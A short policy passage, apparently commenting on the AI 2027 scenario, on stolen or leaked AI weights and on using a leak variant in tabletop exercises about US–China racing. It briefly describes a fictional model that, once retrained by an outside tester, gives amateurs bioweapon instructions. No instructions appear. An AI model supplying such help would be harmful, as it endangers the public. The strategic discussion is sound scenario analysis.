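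If criminals or terrorists stole the weights, the US and Chinese governments would have a common enemy. Both would want to find every copy, and racing ahead would not help them do it. AI 2027 comes close to this story in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. An outside tester retrains the model on public data about biological weapons, and it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The US government thinks that terrorists who got the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. A theft by criminals would also require less skill than one by a state, since the leading companies may not yet be able to stop even criminal groups.

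An employee could also post the weights online, as somebody did with LLaMA. DeepCent would catch up as it does after the theft of Agent-2, but the President would have no foreign government to punish, and probably no reason to attack Chinese datacenters or move forces toward Taiwan. Organizers of tabletop exercises could run this version alongside the usual one, in which China steals the weights. If players refused to pause in both, the likely reason would be China's short lag behind the US. If they refused only when China was the thief, their anger or distrust would matter more than the length of the lag.
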